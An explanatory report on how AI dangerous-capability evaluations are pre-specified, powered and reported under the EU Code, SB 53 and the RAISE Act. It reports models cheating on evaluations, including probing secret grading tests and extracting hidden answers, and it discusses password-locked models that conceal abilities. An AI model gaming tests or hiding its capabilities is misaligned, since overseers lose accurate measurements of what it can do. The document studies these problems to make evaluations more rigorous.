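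The Code requires a signatory's safety framework to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not reached, and to explain how the signatory will decide whether the risk is acceptable. This is close to a decision rule, but the Code doesn't call for a registered plan for each test. The AI Office receives the framework, so a regulator could see if a signatory changed a level after a bad result. The signatory could still choose the metric or exclude data for an individual test after seeing the scores.

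The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which is separate from the model report or system card that the public sees. The provider sends it to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, how staff ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of people and earlier versions. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which prevents the provider from showing only the answers that make its model look harmless.

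The public sees much less than the AI Office does. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive information. An AI Office official might therefore be able to spot a weak elicitation effort that an outside researcher could not, so everyone else depends on the Office having the staff and the willingness to check.

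Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but refusing did not exempt it from Article 55.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. Article 55 requires standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, so the Commission could in principle challenge a provider whose methods fall well below that standard. It is still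 unclear how strictly the Commission will interpret "state of the art".

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties to assess risks, and how the results affect its decision to deploy. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. PREP-Eval calls for the same kind of explanation when a team departs from its plan, but SB 53's requirement applies to the company's general policy, not to individual tests.

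When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

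SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary of results must contain. The invented Apex 2.7 paragraph that scored 2 out of 9 against STREAM's criteria would probably satisfy the duty to summarise that test's results if the developer added a sentence about third-party evaluators. The developer would not need to disclose the 63.7% result unless omitting it made the report misleading. That exception could matter in court, but a prosecutor would first have to learn that the omitted result existed.

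New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. That clause came closer to a reporting standard than anything in California's SB 53, though developers would not have had to publish the records. Amendments in 2026 then brought the act close to SB 53, and its main requirements became a published framework and summaries of risk assessments.

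The table compares these texts, starting with those that have the least legal force.

| Text | Legal force | Pre-specification | Uncertainty reporting | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian post, AAIMES Network | None | State the purpose of the evaluation | Confidence intervals in almost all evaluations | As much as is safe, including conflicts of interest |
| International guide, the Network | None | Define aims in advance; the glossary calls pre-registration best practice | Standard errors, confidence intervals or similar | Aims, settings and limits; the guide does not cover interpretation |
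| AI 800-2 draft, NIST | None; voluntary | Define objectives before choosing benchmarks | Variation from both the model's answers and the choice of questions | Details and data, with qualified claims |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding Article 55 | Risk levels set in a framework; no registered plan for each test | Sample size and statistical power count as evidence of validity | A summary where necessary; the full report goes to the AI Office |
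| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | A published framework with thresholds; no plan for each test | No specific duty | A summary of risk assessments, results and third-party involvement |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | A published framework, as in California | No specific duty | Summaries, much as in California |

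## Which parts of an evaluation must be fixed in advance, and which can stay open?

None of the public guides and laws requires developers to register a plan for each test. One practical reason to hesitate before requiring this is that evaluators can't write down a prompt they haven't found yet.

By the time a drug company starts a confirmatory trial, it has normally settled the formulation and dose in smaller studies, so the protocol can describe the treatment completely and nobody adjusts it to improve the result. An evaluator looking for a model's best performance doesn't know in advance which prompt, tools or computing allowance will produce it, and has to try some, read where the model went wrong, and change something. Changing a drug this way in the middle of a trial would ruin the trial, but an evaluator who skips these steps may badly underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

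Weak elicitation can make an evaluation greatly underestimate a model's abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute. According to *The Elicitation Game* (2025), people have in many cases elicited hidden abilities from models, sometimes long after release. If a protocol fixed the prompt on the first day, the result would depend partly on how good that prompt was.

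The same freedom also lets evaluators pick a convenient result, even when they don't mean to.

### Ten set-ups and one threshold

Suppose staff build ten set-ups for the fictional Apex 2.7, each with a different prompt and tools, and run each one once on the 48 questions. Suppose also that the set-ups are equally good, and that the model's true score with any of them is 55%. To keep the arithmetic simple, count each answer as right or wrong and treat the ten runs as independent. The standard error of a single run is then

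√(0.55 × 0.45 / 48) ≈ 0.072

or 7.2 percentage points. As with the leaderboard variants, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, and the lowest is equally far below the true score. The best set-up will therefore score about 66% and the worst about 44%, although there is nothing to choose between them.

The developer's rule-out threshold is 60%. About one run in four will reach it by luck, so the chance that at least one of the ten runs does is about 95%. The developer has to do further tests if it reports the best run, but can declare the capability absent if it reports the worst.

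A confidence interval doesn't solve this, because it allows for luck within one run but not for somebody having picked that run out of ten. The interval around 44% is about 30% to 58%, which would satisfy even the specimen protocol's rule that the top of the interval must be below 60%.

In this example the true score is below the threshold, so a developer that published 44% would reach the right conclusion with too much confidence. If the true score were 62%, the lowest of ten runs would still average about 51%, and a developer that published that lowest score would wrongly clear the model.

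Real set-ups would not be independent, because they are all tested on the same 48 questions, and a question that one gets wrong will often be one the others get wrong too. Their scores would probably be closer together than 44% and 66%. They would also differ in quality, which is why staff try several. A reader who sees only one score can't tell how much of it came from a good set-up and how much from luck.

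A cautious developer could base the decision on the highest of the ten scores. That protects against a false all-clear, but in the example it would trigger unnecessary further tests about 95% of the time.

### Exploring on practice questions

A better remedy is the international guide's advice to tune on separate questions. Staff run all ten set-ups on practice questions, pick the one that scores highest, and run it on the 48 real questions. If the set-ups are equally good, the winner's 66% in practice was luck, and it will average 55% again on the real questions. If one set-up is better, it will tend to win the practice round and keep its lead. Staff can explore freely in practice because luck on those questions doesn't carry over to the real ones. This requires a second set of questions, which is expensive when microbiology experts have to write them.

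UK AISI's protocol adds some structure to the exploration. Its researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and report both failed and successful attempts. The baseline lets them measure how much a new tool contributed. Reporting failures lets colleagues see every set-up that was tried, not only the best one, although the Institute's stated reason is to avoid duplicated work. Outsiders don't benefit if the record stays inside the organisation. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms and doesn't try to standardise them. This is reasonable, because researchers can agree in advance on how to compare prompts without agreeing on what to write in them.

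They also need to agree on when to stop. Otherwise, staff can stop when the score suits them, early if the developer wants a low score and late if it wants a record high. The plan should therefore fix the number of staff hours, the computing allowance for each attempt and the number of attempts. UK AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their technical skill, expertise and access to computing, so the budget should be based on the threat model. For Apex 2.7, an allowance of a few cents per answer would make little sense if the attackers in the threat model have $15,000.

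Stopping when changes no longer raise the score works badly with small tests, because on 48 practice questions a gain of two or three points is hard to tell from luck. METR's elicitation guidelines, from March 2024, set a rule that depends less on the score. Staff study why the model fails on the practice tasks and fix the most important causes. They can stop once they have fixed every trivial fault and either dealt with all the major types of failure or fixed the top five causes and found new types emerging.

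The guidelines also cover failures that appear in the main test, when it is too late to tune anything. METR sorts failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | In practice | In the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The software cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix all of them | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the attempt as a success |
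| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith effort | Leave as a failure |
| Trade-off: a fix for this task may cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch them over | Patch over if staff decided to do so beforehand; otherwise leave |

METR's rule lets staff intervene after seeing the results. This is defensible because staff decide how to handle each type of failure before the main test begins, and their discretion isn't allowed to lower the total. If the score is significantly lower after staff exclude or rerun attempts, METR counts this as evidence of gaming. The rule suits a test meant to rule out a capability but not a developer's advertising, because counting failed attempts as successes inflates the score.

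A developer could still cheat by labelling an easily fixed fault as a real failure, so METR sets criteria for telling them apart. A fault in the model's habits is spurious if it keeps recurring in mostly the same direction and an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. Staff record the reason for each failure, and a third party can check those reasons against the transcripts. Ideally, another team later tries to improve on the result.

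When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation in this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Evaluators can test such a procedure with a positive control, here a model with a known hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to conceal a capability unless the user supplied a password, then measured how well different elicitation techniques uncovered it. METR suggests a similar check with "password-locked" models.

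The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to tag the log of each run with its purpose, such as debugging, development or final test. If staff have to apply the tag before the run starts, and the system records edits, they can't relabel a disappointing final run as a debugging run without leaving a record.

### Which attempts count

Evaluators also decide which attempts count as successes, and recent models have made this harder by cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

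A month earlier, METR had tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests that would grade its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

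| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. Each row depends on a guess about what the model would have done without cheating: failed every time, done about as well as on its other attempts, or succeeded every time. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

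Because METR already had a standard rule, it could not be accused of choosing 11.3 hours for convenience. It published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. METR instead based its conclusion that the model would not enable fully automated AI research on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

For a safety test, the standard rule is less cautious than counting cheating as success, which follows from the same reasoning that led the specimen protocol to count unresolved steps as correct. But counting cheating as success would put GPT-5.6 Sol far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task would be more informative, and METR's guidelines recommend this for bugs in a task. An evaluator who expects cheating could reserve time for these reruns in the plan and state which figure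 will count if time runs out.

### When the fixed analysis is wrong

METR (2026) also provided a detailed example of how much a result can depend on the statistical model. To estimate a time horizon, METR gives an AI model several attempts, typically eight, at each of about 230 tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs for the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

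Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also contained a penalty that pulled the slope β towards zero and made every curve slightly too shallow. This matters most for strong models, because few tasks are long enough to show where their success rate drops to one half, so the estimate depends more on the slope. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its time horizon is 9 hours. With a slope of 0.8, it is 15.6 hours. When METR removed the penalty, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

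A METR researcher then tried other reasonable analyses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Changing the shape of the curve moved the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the public tasks, which a developer might have trained on, cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes, though Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. A rough correction for errors in the human times gave 7 hours 38 minutes with all tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private ones.

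In the oddest result, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when the researcher counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. A few failures on those easy tasks had been making the curve shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Someone who saw all these figures first could have defended almost any answer between about 5 and 12 hours. METR found that the results of reasonable choices mostly stayed within the published confidence intervals, which were already very wide, and it considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty. Of the 228 tasks in the current suite, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long people take on only five of those. In another post, in January 2026, METR had already warned that many people overstate the precision of time horizons.

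Pre-registration would not have prevented the penalty mistake, because METR would have registered the penalty too. A protocol therefore has to allow corrections. METR handled this correction well by publishing every model's horizon before and after the change, so readers could see its effect.

A team can also fix the method for choosing a curve and leave the choice open. METR's researcher compared the candidates by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the results on that family. A curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted them best. A team could register that comparison before it tests a new model, then use whichever curve predicts best.

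### One trial, two readings

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a planned and an unplanned analysis gave estimates in opposite directions, though neither contained a mistake. For the core tasks that model making a virus, the planned analysis put the success rate with AI at 0.79 times the rate without it. A statistical model the team built afterwards put the ratio for the same tasks at 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35.

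With so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the planned result, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* (2026) by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. One more success in the AI group would have almost closed the gap, and two more would have reversed it. The later model also included the other tasks, some of which had much higher success rates, and the AI group did better on four of the five tasks.

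Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into smaller steps and found that the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets through the early steps of a task is more likely to reach the later ones. A modest early advantage can therefore show up many times.

Both ranges include the possibility of no effect, so the two analyses don't contradict each other. The planned one better answers the team's original question, and the unplanned one suggests a better question for the next trial. Hong and colleagues recommend measuring progress step by step in future studies. A new team could make that its main planned outcome and test whether the advantage appears again.

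The team also registered some exploratory work in its analysis plan. Before unblinding, it listed most of the subgroups in which it would look for differences, such as people with more biology experience. It later added two more, based on how much participants had used AI and YouTube, and identified them as additions. It found no subgroup that clearly benefited more. Because the team reported the whole list, readers know that it didn't search through dozens of subgroups and publish the most interesting one.

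### The case for open-ended red-teaming

Some testing should have very little fixed in advance. The UK AI Security Institute uses two kinds of expert red-teaming. In scenario-based probing, experts check how well a model helps with the defined steps of, say, a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start with a goal as broad as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model can get. Scenario-based probing could follow a fairly detailed protocol, but a script would defeat the purpose of goal-based probing.

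Evaluators can't write a question about a danger that nobody has thought of. The first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list is that evaluators have considered every relevant way a model could cause harm. Open-ended exploration is one of the few ways to find out that this assumption is false.

A discovery made this way can also be strong evidence without any registered plan. If a red-teamer gets a model to produce an attack and an expert confirms that it works, that shows the model can produce the attack, even if the red-teamer had no hypothesis or failed 200 times first. The failures help show how easily an attacker could do the same, so testers should record how many attempts they made and how long these took.

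An unsuccessful search proves much less than a successful one. If an approach works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing it, and one who tries it 20 times still has about a 36% chance. Red-teamers at the Institute usually try each scenario only once, so their failure to find a capability is weak evidence that it is absent, however skilled they are.

A developer can let expert testers decide what to try and still commit in advance to the number of hours, the testers' expertise, their access to a version of the model without safeguards, and publication of what they find. It can also register the results that would move testing from one stage to the next, as in the Institute's pilot approach.

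Staff can then run a confirmatory test of what the experts find. Carro and colleagues expect that a first round of evaluation may change the goals of the next. Suppose red-teamers discover that Apex 2.7 is unusually good at diagnosing contaminated cell cultures, a skill the 48 questions barely cover. Staff could write new questions on that skill, set a threshold and register the analysis before testing the model. If there is no time for this before release, the developer can report the discovery as exploratory and strengthen its safeguards anyway.

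## How many questions and runs does an evaluation need?

A team planning a confirmatory test has to decide how many questions to write and how many times the model will answer each one. Both numbers depend on the decision the test has to support. If a low score will clear a model for release, the team needs enough data to tell a weak model from a stronger one that scored low by chance.

### The statistical analysis plan

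A statistical analysis plan for a rule-out test such as the one on Apex 2.7 should show how the team arrived at its number of questions and attempts, which PREP-Eval doesn't require, along with:

- the quantity that the score estimates, such as the share of laboratory steps the model gets right in a single attempt;
- the unit of analysis, meaning what the team counts as one independent observation (a step, a question or a whole run);
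- the formula for the confidence interval;
- the decision rule, with the chance that it clears a dangerous model and the chance that it fails to clear a harmless one;
- the treatment of missing answers, and of several tests run at once;
- the analyses that the team regards as exploratory.

The first entry matters because the same set of attempts can give very different scores depending on how they are counted. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran software agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

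McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most reports. A plan that uses the maximum also has to fix the number of runs, because the maximum tends to rise with every extra run. With Apex 2.7's average and spread, the best of ten runs would typically score about 60%, and the best of 100 about 68%.

*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that fix software bugs, is a good model for choosing a sample size. The researchers started from the smallest effect that would matter, 10 percentage points, and used two pilots to estimate how much results vary. They kept the pilot data out of the main analysis. With 110 tasks and two attempts at each, the study had a 91.2% chance of detecting a 10-point effect on both of its main measures, and a 28.8% chance for a 5-point effect. The researchers calculated both figures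 before the experiment, so readers know that a null result would be weak evidence against small effects.

Studies that run many statistical tests will get some false alarms by chance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) studied how features such as web search change benchmark results. It corrected its primary tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. It labelled its secondary tests exploratory and reported their results uncorrected.

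### What 48 questions can rule out

The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance puts into an estimate. For a test with n independent questions, each marked right or wrong and answered once, a score of p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 60% on 48 questions has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, either way, from 46% to 74%.

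Suppose the developer wants to show that the model's true score is below 60%, and accepts at most a 5% risk of clearing a model whose true score is exactly 60%. Such a model has a 3.3% chance of getting 22 or fewer questions right and a 6.0% chance of getting 23 or fewer, so the developer can clear a model only if it gets at most 22 right, a score of 46%.

The same rule fails many harmless models. A model whose true score is 45%, well below the line, would get 22 or fewer right only about 60% of the time. Statisticians call this chance the test's power, and the table shows how it changes with the true score.

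| Model's true score | Chance that a 48-question test clears it | Questions needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83% | About 40 |
| 45% | 60% | About 70 |
| 50% | 33% | About 160 |
| 55% | 13% | About 620 |

Halving the distance between the model's true score and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. The developer doesn't know the true score in advance but can estimate it roughly from a pilot or the previous model's result. If it expects the new model to score about 55%, a 48-question test is hardly worth running as a rule-out test.

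The count of 22 comes from exact probabilities. The standard-error formula is an approximation based on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve, and it is less accurate on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a formula that works well on small samples, or a simple Bayesian interval. Standard software calculates both.

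### Comparing two models

A relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with an old one, takes far more questions. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the number each model must answer is about

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

where δ is the difference the developer wants to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a question. To tell 60% from 55% with separate sets of questions, V is 0.24 + 0.2475 and each model needs about 1,530 questions.

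If both models answer the same questions, the developer can compare them question by question. A question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and this comparison cancels out the shared difficulty. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the number of questions needed falls to about 765. With 48 shared questions, the smallest difference the developer could reliably detect is about 20 points, so a finding of "no significant improvement over the last model" would be very weak reassurance.

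*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought these methods to language model evaluation from other experimental sciences. It gives an invented example in which one model, Galleon, leads another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark but trails by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark and by 2.7 on a multilingual one. When the models are compared question by question, only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. The mathematics benchmark has 5,000 questions, while the coding benchmark has 164 and could easily have put the wrong model ahead.

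In another example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but the stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727. The example also assumes that evaluators know the exact probability that a model will answer each question correctly. If each model instead answered each question once, chance variation between attempts would raise the number to about 3,600, under the assumptions Miller makes elsewhere. A target of 1,000 questions is therefore modest for most tests.

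### More questions or more attempts

Writing a good microbiology question is expensive, and asking the model the same question again is cheap. Repeated attempts help, but only up to a point. Miller splits the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

variance = (Q + A / K) / n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of attempts at each. Q measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and A measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same question. More attempts at each question reduce only the error that comes from A. If the questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial for the model, Q is 1/12 and A is 1/6. On 48 questions, the 95% margin of error is 14 points with one attempt at each, 9 points with ten attempts and 8 points with an unlimited number.

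Ten attempts per question still greatly improve a rule-out test. If differences between questions make up one third of the variance, ten attempts raise the chance of clearing a model whose true score is 45% from about 60% to about 95%. If they make up two thirds, the chance rises only to about 80%. A small pilot can show which case applies.

Some evaluators try to remove the variation between attempts by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. Miller advises against this. At zero temperature, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always get it right, and one with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. This turns variation that repeated attempts could average out into variation between questions, which they can't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, the variation between questions triples. Agents also aren't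 fully repeatable at zero temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the standard deviation of agents' scores still exceeded 1.5 points in some set-ups.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Whether the choice of questions should count as a source of uncertainty depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have included.

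With ten attempts at each of 48 evenly spread questions, the margin is about 4 points for benchmark accuracy and 9 for generalised accuracy. Both margins come from the same data, but the first leaves out Q. An attacker's failed experiments won't match the 48 questions, so a claim that a model can't troubleshoot experiments needs the wider margin. Apex 2.7's published interval of 42.1% to 52.5% reflects variation between runs, so it describes benchmark accuracy. A 9-point margin around 47.3% gives an interval of 38% to 56%, with an upper end still below the 60% line but much closer to it.

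Many evaluators report a simple average with one standard error and don't say whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. According to NIST's summary of the report, this method gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy, though repeated attempts would narrow them. For benchmark accuracy, the intervals are too wide. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

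Keller and colleagues also show evaluators how to use generalised linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions and estimates how much they vary. It then uses that estimate to predict how well the model would do on new questions.

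Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The mixed models gave scores similar to those from the simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the mixed models make more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. A developer with one new model and 48 questions has much less data for checking them.

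The method can also reveal problems with a test. On GPQA-Diamond, the question-writers' difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. This is a problem for rule-out tests, which often depend on an expert's judgement that the questions are easier than the real task, because questions that are easy for a microbiologist may be hard for a model, and vice versa.

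In another case, a set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models mostly got the same table problems right on each attempt, but were less consistent on the logic problems. Extra attempts would therefore improve the estimate of the logic score more, while a better estimate of the table score would take more questions.

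### Questions that come in groups

Apex 2.7 earns points for steps, and its 48 questions have 288 of them. If staff treated the steps as 288 independent observations, a 60% score would have a margin of less than 6 points. But a model that misunderstands an experiment will probably get several of its steps wrong, so the later steps of a question tell staff less than the first. A common correction divides the number of items by

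1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With six steps per question and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.5. The 288 steps count as about 115 independent ones, and the margin is about 9 points. Repeated attempts form groups too: ten attempts at 48 questions are not 480 independent observations.

Miller measured the effect of grouping on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error that accounted for grouping was three times the one that ignored it. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals Meta had published for Llama 3 on reading tests were probably too narrow.

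Miller's correction estimates the correlation from the data, so it needs many groups. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that its intervals were still too narrow on small tests, and they prefer a Bayesian model that includes the groups from the start.

### When nothing goes wrong

Some evaluations test for a rare event, such as an agent attacking a system outside its task, and record none. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the event can't happen.

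A better method is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean record surprising. If the event has a 4.9% chance of happening in each run, 60 independent runs will all be clean about 5% of the time. After 60 clean runs, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The kind of guarantee Apollo Research hoped for, that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000, would take about 30,000.

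Even a low limit may be too high for a product with many users, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 incidents in a million uses. The limit also applies only to the conditions that evaluators sampled. Sixty runs of one scenario reveal little about others, so running sixty different scenarios once each would give better evidence about the model's general behaviour.

### When tasks are long and few

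Many tests of AI agents can't reach these numbers. A single task can take an agent hours, and METR's suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. If a model fails all of eight long tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%.

Evaluators can start by repeating the tasks they have, as far as the budget allows. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes a statistical model that needs only five attempts per task, and reports that its estimates closely follow a reference based on 80 attempts. But repetition can't make up for a shortage of tasks, because it doesn't show how much the results depend on which tasks were chosen. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend power calculations for choosing the number of runs too. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement on a fixed set of tasks takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a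 1-point improvement takes about 36.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports 27 separate series in which language models revised the software that they run in. The smallest average improvement that the study could reliably detect was about 6.4 points. Testing every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000. By the study's rough estimate, even unlimited repeats would have lowered that minimum only to about 5.9 points, because the series differed so much from one another.

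The scaffolding can matter as much as the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) scored the reliability of rankings on 22 agent benchmarks from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all real difference). Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored 0.15 to 0.84, because some models work better with one scaffold than another.

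More tasks don't fix this. Suppose the real differences between models and the differences in how well each model suits a scaffold each have a variance of 1. Averaging over two scaffolds cuts the second variance to 0.5, so the reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 however many tasks there are. On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated that adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75.

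Averaging over scaffolds is better suited to leaderboards than to tests for dangerous capabilities. It helps show which model is generally stronger, but an attacker needs only one scaffold that works. A test meant to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore use the best scaffold that staff can build and report results from the others as well.

Some evaluators save money by running only part of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed results to see how much of each benchmark would have been enough to decide which of two agents was better. It took 15% of the tasks for AppWorld, which tests the use of apps, and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left too many comparisons undecided. The share needed also depended on how large a lead counted as a win, so evaluators can't assume that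 15% would be enough for another test.

Huang asks evaluators who use part of a benchmark to report how they chose the tasks, which groups of tasks they had to cover, how large a lead they required and how many comparisons could stay undecided. Evaluators should set the required lead and the limit on undecided comparisons before they see any results. This approach also suits a small set of long tasks. If eight tasks can't settle the question, the plan should let the evaluator conclude that the danger remains unresolved.

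### Who bears the burden of proof

When a result is inconclusive, someone has to decide whether the developer must show that the danger is absent or somebody else must show that it is present. On a 48-question test, 22 or fewer correct answers show that a model's true score is below 60%, and 35 or more show that it is above. A score from 23 to 34 (48% to 71%) shows neither, so the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof.

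Small tests favour the developer if the burden is on showing danger. A model whose true score is 70%, well above the line, would get 35 or more right only about 39% of the time. A shorter test would usually catch it even less often, and the developer usually decides the test's length. If the burden is instead on showing that danger is absent, a small test counts against the developer, which then has a reason to run a bigger one. This is a strong argument for putting the burden on showing absence when the harms are severe and irreversible. METR's 2024 protocol did so for any result whose confidence interval included the threshold.

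The drawback is that harmless models will often fail. Two out of three models with a true score of 50% would fail a 48-question test, and some would face delays or restrictions for no benefit. McCaslin and colleagues want public reporting to help governments avoid both too much and too little caution. Their sample rule is a reasonable compromise because a score above the line leads to further testing and doesn't count as proof of danger. The developer can therefore carry the burden without every failed test blocking a release.

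The 5% error rate is also a choice. A developer worried about a pandemic could set it at 1%, so that a model would have to get 20 or fewer of the 48 questions right to pass. A model with a true score of 45% would then pass less than 40% of the time, so the developer would need a longer test.

Using several tests complicates the rule further. Suppose five independent 48-question tests each measure a skill that an attacker needs, and the developer clears the model if it lacks any one of them. A model exactly at the line on all five has about a 15% chance of passing at least one by luck, so the developer should set a stricter limit for each test. If the five tests instead measure separate routes to the same harm, the model has to pass all of them. This doesn't increase the risk of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, but a harmless model with a true score of 45% on every test would pass all five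 only about 8% of the time. The plan has to state which case applies, because otherwise the developer could choose after seeing which tests the model had passed.

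## Where could a protocol be registered, and who could check it?

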